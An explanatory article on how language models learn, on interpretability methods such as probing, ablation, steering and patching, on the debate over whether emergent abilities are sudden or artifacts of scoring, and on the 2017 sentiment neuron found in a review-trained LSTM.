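# Emergent capabilities in large language models: the evidence from learned neurons and theory-of-mind tests

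## How language models learn, and how researchers look inside them

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on language models. Developers first train a model only to predict text from very large collections of writing, without explicitly teaching it about grammar, sentiment or what a person believes. Since 2017 researchers have nonetheless searched these networks for parts that track such things, and more recently they have given the models tests that psychologists wrote for children. Interpreting either kind of result requires knowing how the networks learn and exactly what the researchers measured.

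### Predicting the next token

A language model processes text as tokens. Common words are single tokens, and other words are split into parts or single bytes. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, give the example of "The man I saw yesterday", which becomes five tokens in Pythia-70m, a small open model built for research. Each token has a number in the model's vocabulary of 50,304. "The" is 510, and " man", with its leading space, is 637. The splitting procedure is not based on grammar, so a plural ending does not reliably get its own token.

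From those five tokens the model computes 50,304 probabilities that sum to 1, one for each token that could come next. A competent speaker of English would put a fair amount on " is" and very little on " are". The probability of a whole text is then the product of these step-by-step probabilities, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write with the chain rule:

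P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) to make this product as large as possible for the training text. Suppose the text continues "is a doctor", and the half-trained model gives " is" a probability of 0.10. The usual measure of error, the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, here 2.30. At a probability of 0.40, the loss would be 0.92. Backpropagation calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss. The training program then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. The text itself supplies the correct next token for each prediction, so nobody has to label it.

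The probabilities themselves come from raw scores called logits, one per token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Only differences between logits matter, since adding 5 to all of them doesn't change any probability. If the logit of " is" is 2 higher than the logit of " are", then " is" is about 7.4 times as probable as " are", whatever the other tokens' logits are. Researchers often report this logit difference instead of the probabilities.

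Softmax also makes the training signal simple. In the example, the correction pushes the logit of " is" up with a strength of 0.90 (1 minus the 0.10 it had) and pushes every other logit down in proportion to the probability that token had. This is the only training signal from the sentence at this point, and it doesn't identify "man" as the subject or as singular.

### Neurons, layers and activations

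A neuron in such a network is one number, computed from other numbers. The network multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function g:

a = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The value a is the neuron's activation. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with every text and at every token. Researchers record activations when they look for a neuron that tracks some property of the text, such as "the subject is plural". They call such a property a feature.

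An artificial neuron is much simpler than a biological one. Solinsky and Pakhomov cite an estimate that simulating a single biological neuron can take 1,000 artificial ones. Researchers also define the term differently. Ferrando and colleagues use "neuron" only for a value that has just come out of a non-linear function, and call any other single number in the network a "unit". Others use the two words interchangeably, which is common in work on older networks.

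A layer is a set of such computations that the network carries out at the same stage, and each layer's output feeds into the next. Pythia-70m has six layers, while GPT-3, the OpenAI model from 2020, has 96.

### Recurrent networks and transformers

The research on learned features covers two designs, recurrent networks and transformers. Wollowski's lecture slides, *Transformers* (2024), describe language models, from the simplest word-counting kind through recurrent networks, as word predictors that give each possible next word a probability. A transformer's final stage does the same. The two designs differ in how information from an early token reaches a later one.

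A recurrent network goes through the text one token at a time and carries a single running memory, a list of numbers of fixed length known as the hidden state. At each step it computes the new state from the old state and the current token:

hₜ = g(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b)

The weights W and U are the same at every step, and the logits come from the latest state. After "The man I saw yesterday", whatever in the state marks the subject as singular must have survived three updates, in the same list of numbers that also holds everything else about the text. Simple recurrent networks tend to lose such information, because every update rewrites the whole state. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, the dominant recurrent design of the 2010s, adds gates, which are learned values between 0 and 1 that control each memory cell:

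new cell value = keep gate × old value + write gate × candidate value

With the keep gate near 1 and the write gate near 0, a cell can hold a value almost unchanged across many tokens.

A transformer, the design behind most large language models since its introduction in 2017, keeps a separate list of numbers for every token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this list the residual stream and treat it as a channel through which the layers communicate. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector that stands for the token. Each layer then takes values from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in:

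stream after layer = stream before layer + attention output + feed-forward output

Because layers add to the stream and do not overwrite it, information stays there until some later layer cancels it.

The attention output comes from attention heads, the only components that move information between positions. For each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value vector from the stream. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key at every position up to and including the current one, and softmax turns these scores into weights that sum to 1. The head then adds up the value vectors using these weights, transforms the sum and adds it to the stream at the current position. Queries and keys determine which earlier tokens contribute and values determine what they contribute, two calculations that Elhage and colleagues stress are separate. The feed-forward part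 works on each position alone. It contains the neurons in the strict sense, each of which adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the neuron's activation.

Solinsky and Pakhomov began their study with a hypothesis about how these parts could produce the right verb form after "The man I saw yesterday". The embedding of " man" contains a pattern that marks a singular noun. At the last position, " yesterday", an attention head has a query that matches the key at " man", so the head copies the pattern into the last stream, changing it to indicate that a singular verb is due. The network then compares the last stream with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. The vectors for " is", " says" and " does" share the changed pattern, so their logits rise. A network can work this way, but experiments are needed to determine whether a given model does.

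Such experiments are easier because the last stream is a sum. Each logit is therefore a sum too, so a researcher can calculate how much any one head or neuron directly adds to the logit of " is".

### What designers specify and what training supplies

People choose a model's architecture (how many layers, how wide a stream, how many heads), training objective and data, but not the values of its weights, which start out random. Trained models pick up things that no programmer enters by hand, such as that apples grow on trees and that the verb "bring" requires an object, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) add in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers need not understand the mechanisms behind a learned capability, and almost never do. Every capability learned this way is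 "emergent" in one of the word's several senses.

Developers of chat assistants add later rounds of training that adjust the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. This gives developers more influence over the model's behaviour, but the training process still determines how the model produces that behaviour internally.

The training objective defines a good prediction but not how the network should arrive at one. For example, after "The keys to the cabinet", a network that tracks the subject would correctly favour the verb " are", while one that matches the verb to the nearest noun would favour " is". Both methods give the same answer after "The keys" alone, and many sentences in ordinary text are that easy. Training favours whatever lowers the loss over all the training text, which may be the general rule, the shortcut, or a mixture of the two. For this reason, Millière and Buckner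 (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, reject the argument that a model has no interesting capacity because it "only" predicts the next token. They call this the Re-description Fallacy because it restates what the model does without addressing the mechanism, which was the point in dispute.

### Evidence from tests and evidence from inside

There are two ways to find out which method a model has learned. One is to test its behaviour. A researcher gives the model a text and records the answer it generates, or compares the probabilities of two continuations such as " is" and " are". Anyone with access to a model can do this, even if it is a commercial model whose weights are secret. It is harder to infer from a score whether the model has the capacity being tested. Test items and their answers may have been in the training data. A test that measures a skill in people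 may also fail to measure it in a model, because its designers relied on assumptions about how people arrive at their answers. Millière and Buckner point out that performance can overstate or understate competence. A model can score well by using a shortcut, or fail for a reason incidental to the capacity in question, as when a person who knows the grammar loses track of a long sentence.

Carefully varied tests narrow the possibilities. To go further, a researcher has to measure the model's activations, which in practice requires an open model or a job at the company that owns the model. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish two ways to search. A researcher can start with a component and ask what it does, or start with a concept, such as grammatical number, and look for a component that corresponds to it.

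In either case, researchers usually conclude that some activation represents some feature. Millière and Buckner take three conditions for such a claim from a 2023 paper by Harding: the activation carries information about the feature, it influences the model's output in a way that suits the task, and it can misrepresent the feature. The common methods differ in how much of this they can establish.

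**Correlation.** The researcher runs many texts through the model and checks whether an activation rises and falls with the feature, for instance whether a neuron's activation is high after plural subjects and low after singular ones. The neuron may instead be tracking something that often accompanies the feature, such as a final "s". *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that a strong activation can have no effect if a later layer cancels it. Most neurons also respond to several unrelated features.

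**Probing.** A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to detect the feature from a whole set of activations while the model's weights stay fixed. Good accuracy on new texts shows that the information can be extracted, but not necessarily that the model represents it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right apparatus might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word. A probe can also learn the task itself rather than reveal what the model has encoded. Researchers therefore train a second probe on randomised labels. If it also does well, the first probe's accuracy is only weak evidence that the model encodes the feature.

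In **ablation**, the researcher switches off part of the network, by setting a neuron to zero or to its average value, and observes what gets worse. Neuroscientists draw similar inferences from brain lesions. Ferrando and colleagues note that zero may be a value the neuron never takes in normal operation, in which case the damage comes from giving later layers unusual input. They also note that other components may compensate for the missing one and hide its role.

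**Steering.** Here the researcher pushes the activations in a chosen direction while the model runs, and checks whether the output shifts accordingly:

new activations = old activations + α × v

The vector v is often the average activation on texts with the feature minus the average on texts without it, and α sets how strongly v is applied. v can also be a direction found by a probe. If adding the probe's "plural" direction makes " are" more likely, that direction affects the output, which the probe's accuracy alone could not show. If the direction also represents other features, adding it will change those too.

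In **patching**, the researcher copies an activation from one run of the model into another. In Millière and Buckner's example, the researcher first runs the model on "The capital of France is" and stores its activations. The researcher then runs it on "The capital of Germany is", and the model answers "Berlin". A third run repeats the Germany prompt with one activation replaced by its stored value from the France run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation carries information the model uses to produce the answer. Researchers usually measure the change in the logit difference between the two cities, and they repeat the procedure for each component and position. Patching has an advantage over ablation because it inserts a value that the network produced on an ordinary sentence. It can also test one feature at a time if the two prompts differ in a single respect.

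Zhang and colleagues grade these methods by how well they support causal claims. They class the size of activations as merely correlational evidence, probing as weak, and ablation and patching as strong, though the strong methods require more computing because each intervention needs its own run. Even the strong methods' results depend on the set-up, since another pair of prompts or another measure of the output can change which components appear to matter. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats a caution from the interpretability researchers Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda that a patching result is evidence that a component contributed under the conditions of the experiment, not a full account of the model's algorithm.

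## What "emergent" means when said of a language model

Some researchers call a language model's command of verb agreement emergent only because the model learned it in training and no programmer wrote it in. Others use the word to claim much more, and those further claims need different evidence.

The philosopher George Henry Lewes coined the term in 1877, and the physicist Philip Anderson popularised the idea with his 1972 essay "More Is Different", as Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) recount in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. Anderson held that a large collection of particles has properties nobody could work out by extrapolating from a few of them. Writers on language models now use the word for at least four claims:

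- Nobody designed the ability.
- Smaller models lack the ability and larger ones have it. This is the definition that Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, and it is the most common one in the research literature.
- The ability appears suddenly, at a size nobody could have predicted from smaller models.
- A few new variables inside the network come to summarise a great many details, so that someone who knows those variables can predict the behaviour without tracking every weight. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, want to reserve the word for cases like this, in line with its use in the study of complex systems.

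Any of these can hold without the others. An ability that nobody designed may improve smoothly with model size, starting from the smallest model. A jump can also happen without emergence in Krakauer and colleagues' sense. Their example is a computer program that does nothing useful until someone adds its final loop.

### The model that "picked up" Bengali

In April 2023 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* reported that a Google system had "adapted on its own" after someone prompted it in Bengali, which the presenter, Scott Pelley, claimed it was not trained to know. James Manyika, a Google vice president, said on the programme that after very little prompting "it can now translate all of Bengali", BuzzFeed News reported. A CBS spokesperson later told The Daily Beast that the system was PaLM, a large Google language model, not the chatbot Bard.

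Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, replied that PaLM's training data included Bengali. Google's paper on the model put the share at 0.026%, which is roughly 200 million of the 780 billion tokens in the training set. The linguist Emily Bender objected to the claim that the model could translate "all of Bengali", asking how anyone could test that (AIwire, 2023).

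Google's engineers may well have never set Bengali translation as a training task, in which case the ability was undesigned. But an ability that nobody programmed can still come from the training data, and a few prompts can bring out what a model learned from the Bengali in its training text. The broadcast gave no evidence for the stronger claims. It included no scores from smaller versions of PaLM, no curve that showed a jump and no measurement of the network's activations. Manyika did use the phrase "all of a sudden", but he was describing a new research effort at Google to cover a thousand languages.

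### Absent in small models, present in large ones

Wei and colleagues looked for emergent abilities in published results on the large models of 2020 to 2022: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. They plotted each model's score against the computation used to train it, measured in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations). Most of the tests used few-shot prompting, which puts a handful of solved examples in the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. An ability counted as emergent if models scored at chance up to some scale and well above chance beyond it.

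| Task | Smallest model to succeed | Parameters | Training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Answering truthfully where people often err (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
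| Judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Gaining from step-by-step reasoning on maths word problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Gaining from written intermediate steps in 8-digit addition | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |

The last row shows that the definition does not require a giant model. Forty million parameters was tiny even in 2022, but smaller versions gained nothing from writing out the steps.

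Results on the Word in Context test show that extrapolation could fail badly. When given one solved example, GPT-3 performed at chance at every size. GPT-3's developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause, and they proposed building a model of similar size that processes text in both directions. PaLM later succeeded at 540 billion parameters with the same one-directional design as GPT-3.

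Each threshold in the table depends on the model family as well as the task. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, PaLM beat chance with 62 billion parameters, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion had not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons. A year later Meta's LLaMA, with 13 billion parameters, outscored the largest GPT-3 on MMLU. "Absent in smaller models" therefore describes a family of models trained in one way at one time, and better design or training can lower the threshold considerably.

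### How steady progress can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo asked in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) whether the suddenness came from the models or from the scoring. Their argument starts from the loss on each token, which tends to fall smoothly as models grow. For a model with N parameters they take it to follow a power law, with constants c > 0 and α < 0:

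loss(N) = (N/c)^α

The probability of the correct token then rises smoothly too:

p(N) = exp(−loss(N))

Now suppose the task is an addition whose answer is L tokens long, and the researcher gives credit only if every token is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the model succeeds with probability

exact match ≈ p × p × … × p = p^L

Another researcher might count the wrong tokens in the same answers, a measure close to what Schaeffer and colleagues call token edit distance. The expected number is about L(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. For an answer of five tokens the two measures come out like this:

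| Probability p that each token is right | Exact match, p⁵ | Expected wrong tokens, 5(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.70 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.90 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 14 percentage points to the exact-match score, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 42. At p = 0.2 the model gets about 3 answers in 10,000 right, so it will almost always score zero on a test of a hundred questions.

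One of the best-known jumps looks like ordinary improvement after this calculation. Berti and colleagues report that on three-digit addition, the GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, the one with 13 billion scored 8% and the one with 175 billion scored 80%. If we treat each answer as three independent digits, those scores correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% accuracy per digit. Digit accuracy then rose more slowly per doubling of model size between the two larger models than between the two smaller ones. The calculation is rough, because GPT-3's tokens can hold several digits and errors are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues concede.

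Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3 models of four sizes, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Performance on the longer answers seemed to jump with model size when scored by exact match, but the same outputs improved gradually when scored by token edit distance. The researchers then generated enough additional test questions to detect very low success rates, and found that even the smallest model beat chance on exact match.

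For other model families they had to work from published scores. Of the 39 preferred measures in BIG-Bench, at most 5 showed any sign of a jump. More than 92% of the emergent abilities on Wei's hand-annotated list appeared under exact match or multiple-choice grading. Multiple choice involves no long string of tokens, but it also has a threshold, because the model scores zero on a question until the correct option becomes its most probable one. When the team rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, which is based on the squared error of the probabilities, the jumps disappeared.

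They also deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. In small networks that compressed and reconstructed photographs, the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the number of photographs with an error below a chosen cutoff rose sharply. Transformers that classified handwritten characters showed a similar rise when a sequence of images counted as correct only if every image in it was classified correctly.

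Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that some published cases of emergent abilities look like products of the analysis, but they did not rule out that language models can have such abilities. Their argument also concerns how suddenly abilities appear. It does not affect the observation that GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters could usually add three-digit numbers, while the version with 6 billion almost never could.

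### Why the jumps did not go away

The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts the arithmetic but disputes its importance. In Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), he compares a model to an athlete training to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete jumps a little higher every week, but the chance of clearing the hurdle goes from almost zero to almost certain within a short time. Many real tasks are like the hurdle, especially those that need a long chain of reasoning in which one wrong step ruins the result. Researchers often can't break such a task into simpler parts before some model has solved it, so they may not be able to predict what the next model can do even if they can forecast its loss precisely.

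Jason Wei made a similar point in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and there is no obvious way to decide how much credit to give 37. Berti and colleagues give an example of how odd partial credit can become. If a model answers 2724 when asked for 4237 + 5487, it is only one digit away from the correct answer, 9724, by edit distance, but it is wrong by 7,000. They also think the BIG-Bench analysis set the threshold for a jump too high. Schaeffer and colleagues required the gap between the best and worst scores to be more than 100 times the typical step from one model size to the next. If four models scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the gap would be only 8.5 times the typical step.

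These replies are about which measure matters. Whether any jumps remain on smooth measures is a factual question, on which Wei and colleagues had already reported mixed evidence in 2022. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss improved in small models whose scores were still at chance, which supports the sceptics. But on one of the six, converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, the loss curve also had a large kink.

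Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) provided stronger evidence in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and plotted test scores against training loss instead of model size. Models with the same loss performed similarly regardless of size. On eight of the twelve test sets, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four (two of exam questions and two of maths word problems), every model stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.11 for the correct token. Scores then climbed gradually. The 2.2 threshold applies only to this tokenizer and this text, but it was the same for all four sets.

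For the exam questions, Du and colleagues also checked two smooth measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and still found the threshold. Their analysis shows that the Brier score can improve without the model learning any answers. A model that knows nothing gets its best score, 0.75 (lower is better), by giving each of four options a probability of 0.25. A model that starts out confidently wrong can therefore improve smoothly towards 0.75 just by spreading its guesses. In their models, the Brier score fell before the threshold, but not below 0.75. A smooth curve on this measure is weak evidence that an ability was growing all along, unless the score becomes better than that of an evenly spread guess.

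### The role of chance in training

Most scaling curves have one trained model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers at each size on two artificial tasks, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. In one task, the models trained on adding numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. The smallest models all failed. Above a minimum size, the runs split into two clusters, one that did well on the longer numbers and one that did poorly, with few runs in between. As size increased, the share of successful runs rose gradually.

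This explains how a single curve can mislead in either direction. Suppose the chance of success at four model sizes is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%. A researcher who trains one model at each size may well see two failures followed by two successes and report a jump between the second and third sizes. Another researcher using different seeds could place the jump elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues found some seeds in their data that gave an almost straight line and others that gave a sudden jump.

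The clusters remained when the team replaced exact match with a smooth measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. Clusters also appeared in a language setting. The team took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters, randomised its last attention layer and its output layer, and retrained 80 copies on news text mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, one group of copies scored close to zero on MMLU and another scored 25% or more. Guessing yields 25%, so a score near zero means that the model was not producing valid answers. Some of what "emerges" on this test is therefore the tendency to answer with one of the options.

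In a third experiment, models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules. One rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb, as English requires, and the other moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. For "The unicorn that can sing does move", the English rule gives "Does the unicorn that can sing move?", while the other gives "Can the unicorn that sing does move?" Most six-layer models trained on identical data scored 100% on sentences where the rules give different questions, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied the wrong rule. Three-layer models clustered around 70% and applied neither rule reliably. Findings from a single trained network may therefore not hold for another trained with the same design and data.

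Chance also affects when a model acquires an ability during training. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models at five sizes between 14 million and 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size and copies saved at many points in training. In one test, the model reads the numbers from 1 to 9 followed by 1 to 8, and should predict 9. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned to do this, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average. In the run they plot, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two saved copies. That probability is a smooth measure of a single token, so neither p^L nor a scoring threshold can explain the rise. However, saved copies are up to 1,000 training steps apart, so the rise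 could have taken that long.

Other recent results are mixed. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 analysis by Sun and Wang of two snapshots of a public leaderboard, with 1,186 and 4,569 models, that found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. Pooling models would produce a gentle slope even if each family jumped at a different size, so this result is weaker evidence against sudden emergence than it first appears. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text and found that models below a certain size memorised almost none of the biographical facts, a transition that also appeared in the loss. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports breaks that coincide across several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness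 as contested. Evidence from controlled training runs seems good enough to say that some abilities arrive abruptly in a given run. It gives much less support to the idea that an ability appears at the same critical size in every model.

### Many abilities or one?

Lu and colleagues proposed in 2023 that most of the listed abilities are a single one, in-context learning, by which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Almost all of Wei and colleagues' tests supplied such examples, but Lu and colleagues tested models without them. Berti and colleagues report that models from four families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon) then scored only slightly above guessing on all but two of 22 tasks. The exceptions were a test of knowledge about Hindu traditions, which depends on memory, and a test of the grammar of nonsense words. Lu and colleagues concluded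 that instruction tuning, the later training that makes models follow requests, improves general performance without creating a genuine ability to reason.

Berti and colleagues doubt that this conclusion still holds for newer models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which were trained specifically to reason and were themselves superseded well before the end of 2026. The proposal fits the older results better. If larger models are simply better at using examples, that would explain why so many unrelated tasks seemed to become possible at similar sizes. In-context learning is still emergent in one sense, since no one programmed it, but the proposal reduces the number of separate abilities that need explaining. It also means that a score obtained with solved examples in the prompt may reflect how well the model uses examples more than what it could already do.

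### When a few variables summarise the network

Krakauer and colleagues think the whole dispute over curves misses the main question. Their standard example is a fluid. Predicting its flow from its molecules would require the position and momentum of each one. Fluid dynamics instead uses a few bulk quantities, such as pressure and total mass. Once these are known, the molecular details add nothing useful to the prediction, whether or not anything changes suddenly.

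For a language model, the equivalent would be a small set of internal variables that predict its behaviour on some task, so that a researcher could ignore the individual weights and activations. Krakauer and colleagues list five signs of emergence, at least some of which should be present: a new organisation that comes with size, a phase transition, compressed representations that the system uses, a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities, and generalisation to different tasks. Test scores alone can't establish emergence in this sense, whatever the shape of the curve.

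They also ask for more evidence of emergence in trained systems than in physical ones. Water molecules are alike and follow simple rules, so any complex pattern in their collective behaviour is absent from the individual molecules. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing, and training adjusts each of its weights individually, so its complex behaviour may only reproduce structure already in the text.

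Othello-GPT is one of the closest candidates for emergence that Krakauer and colleagues discuss. Its creators trained a transformer only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello and found that the model's activations encoded the state of the board, which the training data did not show. Krakauer and colleagues hesitate to call this emergent because a later study described the internal model of the board as a large collection of separate rules of thumb, and because they see only weak evidence that the network relies on that model to choose moves.

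The experiments of Baherwani and colleagues partly meet this standard. When their models learned to continue the repeated numbers, two kinds of attention head stopped spreading their attention almost evenly and began to follow a clear pattern. One kind attends to the preceding token. The other attends to the token that should come next, so at the second 8 it attends to the 9 that followed the first 8. The researchers then patched the attention patterns of 16 heads from the newly successful model into the copy saved just before it, and this recovered most of the missing performance. This links a sudden change in behaviour to an identifiable change inside the network. However, 16 heads is a third of all those in Pythia-70m, and the researchers ran the test on single prompts. They have found parts that cause the behaviour, but they have not given a compact description that makes the remaining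 details unnecessary.

The same distinctions apply to learned neurons and theory-of-mind tests. If a network trained only to predict the next byte of product reviews contains a neuron that follows sentiment, that supports the claim that nobody designed the feature. By itself, it doesn't show whether smaller models lack the feature or whether it appeared suddenly. It would support the complex-systems claim only if the neuron's value could replace many others in predicting what the network does, which has to be tested by ablation or steering. False-belief scores that rise from older, smaller models to newer, larger ones fit Wei and colleagues' definition only loosely, because the models also differ in their data and later training. How sudden the rise looks depends on the scoring rule. If a model must answer all eight versions of a story correctly to pass, and its errors are independent, then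 a model that gets each version right 70% of the time passes about 6% of the stories, and one that does so 95% of the time passes about 66%.

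## A single neuron that tracks sentiment

In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015), Karpathy, Johnson and Li trained LSTMs to predict the next character in Tolstoy's *War and Peace* (about 3.3 million characters) and the source code of the Linux kernel (about 6.2 million). They then coloured each character in passages of text according to the value of a single memory cell. One cell started every line at a high value and fell slightly with each character until the line break, so it worked as a counter of line length. Another switched on inside quotation marks. In the Linux code, some cells switched on inside comments or inside the condition after an "if", and one became more active as the code was indented further.

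Such cells are useful for prediction because a closing quotation mark is likely only if a quotation is open. The quotation cell kept its value over a passage of about 230 characters, although the training procedure could trace an error back through only 100. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that such cells develop on shorter passages and then also work on longer ones. They identified the cells by looking at coloured text, and did not count how often the quotation cell was wrong or change its value to see whether the predictions changed.

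### The unit in the review network

Two years later, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever at OpenAI found a unit that tracked sentiment. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), they asked whether a network could learn a useful summary of a text's meaning by predicting it one byte at a time. Earlier networks trained on novels had judged product reviews rather poorly, and the team suspected that novels were the wrong training text. They therefore used 82 million Amazon reviews from 1996 to 2014, about 38 billion bytes.

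The network was a multiplicative LSTM with one layer of 4,096 units. In this variant of the LSTM, the current byte has more influence on how the old state turns into the new one. The team trained the network for a month on four graphics processors, in a single pass through the reviews. Its final average loss was 1.12 bits per byte, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.46 for the correct next byte. Training used no labels for whether a review was favourable.

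To see what the network had learned, the team fed it labelled reviews and recorded the value of every unit after the last byte, squeezed into the range from −1 to 1. On these values they trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives each unit a weight:

P(positive) = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆a₄₀₉₆ + b)

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The classifier's training minimised its error plus a penalty on the size of the weights, known as an L1 penalty:

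error + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₄₀₉₆|)

Under this penalty, a weight stays at exactly zero unless its unit reduces the error by enough to outweigh the penalty, so the classifier uses few inputs. It reached 91.8% on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of sentences from film reviews, where the previous record was 90.2%. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), 11 labelled examples were enough to match an earlier system that needed 6,920. The team noticed that the classifier was using surprisingly few units, then found that one of them was highly predictive by itself.

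Radford and colleagues tested this unit on IMDB film reviews. Its final values formed two separate humps, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A cut-off between them classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, while a classifier using all 4,096 units reached 92.88%. They took the small gap to suggest that this unit held almost everything the network retained about sentiment.

The unit's value also changed as the network read. Words like "best" and "horrendous" caused large shifts, and so did the ends of sentences. In "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", the value dropped after "lost" and dropped further at the end, although "in the film" is neutral.

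Finally, the team had the network write reviews with the unit held at +1 or −1 for every byte. At +1 it produced texts such as "Best hammock ever! Stays in place and holds it's shape." At −1 it produced complaints, including one about a package that "was blank and has no barcode. A waste of time and money." All the negative samples contained negative sentences, but some also contained positive ones, such as "Great little item." The team thought this might reflect the training data, which had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

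### What correlation, decoding and intervention each establish

The two humps show a correlation between high values and favourable IMDB reviews. The unit could still be tracking something that accompanies sentiment, such as words about refunds and broken parts. The test on film reviews makes this less likely, because people use different words to complain about films than about products such as cables and cribs.

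The 92.30% score is evidence from decoding. It shows that a classifier can recover the sentiment of new reviews from the unit. Whether a decoding result reflects the network or the classifier depends on how much the classifier could have learned by itself, and Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They trained probes to identify the part of speech of each word from the activations of ELMo, a recurrent language model of the time. For comparison they set a control task, in which every word in the vocabulary received one of the same 45 tags at random and kept it wherever it occurred. "Cat" might always be tag 10. Since nothing in the language connects "cat" with its random tag, a probe can learn the task only by memorising it. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

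selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The control shows that much of the neural probe's accuracy could come from memorising which words are usually nouns. Without it, the neural probe would look as good as the linear one. The choice of control also matters. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has a single tag in the control, which makes the control a test of pure memory and unlike language. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still presents the measure as a baseline for probes.

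The sentiment unit does well by this standard, because a cut-off on one number can memorise almost nothing. Picking the best of 4,096 units leaves some room for luck, but not nearly enough to get 92% of a large test set right.

However, even a perfectly selective probe does not show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. If a network kept the last fifty words in memory to get the grammar right, a probe could also read the sentiment of those words from that memory, even though the network's predictions might not depend on sentiment at all.

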